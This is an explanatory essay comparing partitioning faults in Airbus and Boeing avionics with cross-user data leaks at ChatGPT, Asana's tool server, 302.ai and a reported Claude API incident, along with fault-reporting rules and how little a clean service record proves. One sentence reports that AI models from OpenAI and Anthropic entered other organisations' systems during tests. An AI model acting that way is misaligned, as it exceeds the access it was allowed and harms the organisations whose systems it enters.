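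Some avionics systems on Airbus A350s in service lost contact with the network. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017), analysis showed that this could happen after 149 hours (about six days) of continuous power. The fault affected the core processing modules, which host applications, and the remote data concentrators, which connect other equipment to the network. Airlines reported effects ranging from a loss of redundancy to the complete loss of a function. EASA required a reset on the ground within 30 days, and then at least every 149 hours.

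Airbus later produced new software for both kinds of equipment. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018) lets operators stop the resets once they have installed it.

EASA refers to an internal timer but does not explain what goes wrong with it. One possibility is a counter that runs out of room. A 32-bit counter that goes up every 125 microseconds would overflow after

2³² × 0.000125 seconds ≈ 536,871 seconds ≈ 149.1 hours

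The match could be a coincidence, but a similar fault had already occurred on another aircraft. In an earlier directive, the FAA (2015) reported that a counter in the 787's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. All the units could then shut down together, causing the aircraft to lose its alternating-current power.

### Whether partitioning failed

None of these directives describes an application that changed another application's data or took its processor time. New platform software fixed the A350 problem, so the fault was in the layer beneath the partitions. The 787's age check is also a platform service. In both cases, the memory tables and time windows could have worked correctly.

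One fault on the 787 still exposed both the airspeed and engine displays, which in a federated design might well have used different equipment with different bugs. EASA lists such common faults among its concerns about shared computers.

Spare modules of the same type offer little protection, because modules that start together may also reach the time limit together. The A380 had the same 149-hour limit as the A350, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0209R1* (2019) warned that several of the A380's processing modules could stop sending messages. Running identical software on separate computers does not remove the risk either, as the generator control units show.

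Four directives are a small part of the service record, so they cannot show that partitioning has never failed in flight. Directives also cover only unsafe conditions. If one application corrupted another's data without endangering the aircraft, the only record might be in a supplier's problem reports.

### ChatGPT's shared connections

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to the software that fetched user information from a cache. The server kept a pool of connections to the cache and reused each one for many users.

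Suppose Ana opens ChatGPT and the server asks the cache for her conversation titles. The server cancels the request and returns the connection to the pool before the reply arrives. Ben's request then uses the same connection, and the server reads Ana's titles as the reply to his request.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type for the new request, and the user got an error message. But if Ben had also asked for a list of titles, the server accepted Ana's list as his. The check on data type had the same weakness as a check on a message's format. The equivalent mistake on an aircraft computer would be for the kernel to switch partitions without restoring a register.

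At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a surge of cancelled requests, which made a bug in an open-source library much more likely to expose user data. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the payment details of 1.2 percent of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. Some subscription emails also went to the wrong people.

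OpenAI patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. It also searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong user. It believed very few people's data had reached someone else, but could not rule out earlier leaks because the bug had been in the library before the surge.

The mix-up happened in the software that delivered data to the user's screen. The language model played no part in it, so separate contexts for each user would not have prevented it.

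### Asana's tool server

Asana, which makes software for managing work, released a tool server on 1 May 2025 so that customers' AI assistants could search their projects and tasks. On 4 June, Asana discovered that the server could show one company's data to another. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the bug seems to have been there since the release, which would mean it went unnoticed for 34 days.

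Asana took the server offline and corrected the code. It found no sign of an attack and no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the fault affected about 1,000 customers. That number is closer to an upper limit than a count of leaks, because Asana notified every customer with a user who had tried the server.

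The failure was probably in an access check, but Jessica Lyons reported in The Register that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. A missing search filter or a mistake about which company a user belonged to would fit the description, and the two would need different tests.

Asana asked customers to check the data they had obtained from the server and delete anything that was not theirs. This is harder with an agent than with a person who opened the wrong file. The agent might have combined another company's task with the customer's own data in a summary, or saved it in a memory store. Unless the harness recorded the sources of each summary, the customer would have no reliable way to find the other company's data.

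### Cases from 2026

On 5 June 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude API, which lets other programs use the model, had sent them answers to other users' prompts. This is the most serious report of the year, but it remains unconfirmed. cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes a widely shared case in which one person's task appeared in an unrelated user's response. The disruption affected five models and lasted about three hours.

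Anthropic's status page recorded "elevated errors" and did not mention a leak. TechRound reported that the company was investigating the claim. The OECD's incident monitor describes the event as an outage in *Global Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026).

cside, which sells browser security, suspects a shared cache or connection like the one at OpenAI, but its evidence consists of screenshots and users' accounts. There is another possible explanation. A model that receives an empty prompt by mistake can produce fluent text on an unrelated subject, and the user would not be able to tell this from a stranger's answer. Anthropic could distinguish the two by searching its logs for a request that matched the text.

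The evidence is better for a leak at the AI service 302.ai. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that one of the company's storage areas exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported no confirmed malicious access. Because the failure was in the storage's access control, outsiders could have read the saved conversations even if the agent had kept every user's context separate.

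Some apparent leaks are not isolation failures. In July 2026, people found Claude conversations through Google, but Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) explains that users had created a public link to each conversation. The software worked as designed, although some users may have expected only the link's recipient to see the conversation.

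OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in July that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests (Euronews, *Anthropic admits its most powerful AI model hacked into three organisations' systems*, 2026). The boundary in those cases was between an agent and the outside world, not between two users.

### Who has to report a failure

The table sets the failures side by side, along with what their public accounts leave unresolved.

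| Failure | Layer | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787, 2020 | Age check in the platform | Why it stops after 51 days |
| Airbus A350 and A380, 2017 | Timer in shared equipment | What goes wrong with the timer |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Shared connections to a cache | Whether data leaked before 20 March |
| Asana, 2025 | Probably an access check in the tool server | The coding error, and whether anyone saw another company's data |
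| Claude, 2026 | Unknown | Whether any data leaked |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Access control on storage | Whether anyone misused the files |

Aviation law requires manufacturers and airlines to report certain faults to the regulator, which can then order a remedy. Under an EASA directive, nobody may operate an affected aircraft without following the instructions, unless the authorities grant an exemption. Regulators in other countries can adopt the same remedy, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2017) applied the A350 remedy in the United States within seven weeks. EASA extended it to the A380 within three months.

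Formal orders can still arrive late. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) shows that Boeing first wrote to 787 operators on 18 January 2020. The FAA's directive took effect 80 days later, on 7 April. An aircraft switched on the day Boeing wrote, and left on, would have been on for 51 days by 9 March. Until the directive took effect, its safety depended on the airline following Boeing's instructions.

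Reporting a fault to a regulator also does not necessarily make it public. The FAA marked its notification to authorities in other countries as not for release. The public directive followed five days later with much the same information.

Companies that run AI services have more choice about what they disclose. Privacy laws in many countries require them to report leaks of personal data, but not errors such as a wrong discount on an invoice. These laws also don't generally require a company to publish the technical cause of a leak. OpenAI published the cause anyway and sent its patch to the library's maintainers so that others could use it, but nobody could require other companies to install it. Asana planned to provide its full report only on request.

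The accounts from AI companies also lack the figures needed to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI gave the share of subscribers affected, but not the number of subscribers or the number of requests the server had handled. For the 787, the FAA counted 961 aircraft worldwide, and airlines record how many hours each one flies.

### How much a clean record is worth

Even with complete reporting, a service record has the same limit as testing. If 961 aircraft each flew ten hours a day, they would fly about 3.5 million hours a year. By the 3/*n* rule, a year without a partitioning failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about one in 1.2 million hours. The same fleet would need about 855 years without a failure to support a rate below one in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that airlines would recognise every failure.

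That assumption is much weaker for agents. None of the AI cases in the table involves a memory store or a model's poor judgement, although experiments have repeatedly produced both kinds of failure. This is probably because people notice a stranger's name or an open folder, but an answer that is wrong because the agent applied another user's convention looks like an ordinary mistake.

Suppose a salesperson's note puts the wrong discount on 100 of finance's invoices in a year. Someone notices 2 percent of the errors, and traces one in ten of those to the memory store. The probability that nobody reports a memory fault all year is

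(1 − 0.02 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the store caused no errors, the probability would be 1, so a year without reports should lower the finance manager's odds that the store has this problem by only 18 percent.

Faults in the model server can be just as hard to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a faulty server setting, introduced in August 2025, that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users could see that error, but few would have noticed if the same fault had changed a discount from 10 to 15 percent.

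An operator can estimate how many faults go unnoticed by planting harmless ones, much as engineers inject faults into a kernel. If staff report two of 50 misleading notes planted in the memory store, they detect about 4 percent, so three reports of real faults would suggest that about 75 had occurred. The estimate would be rough because it relies on only two detections, and planted notes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.
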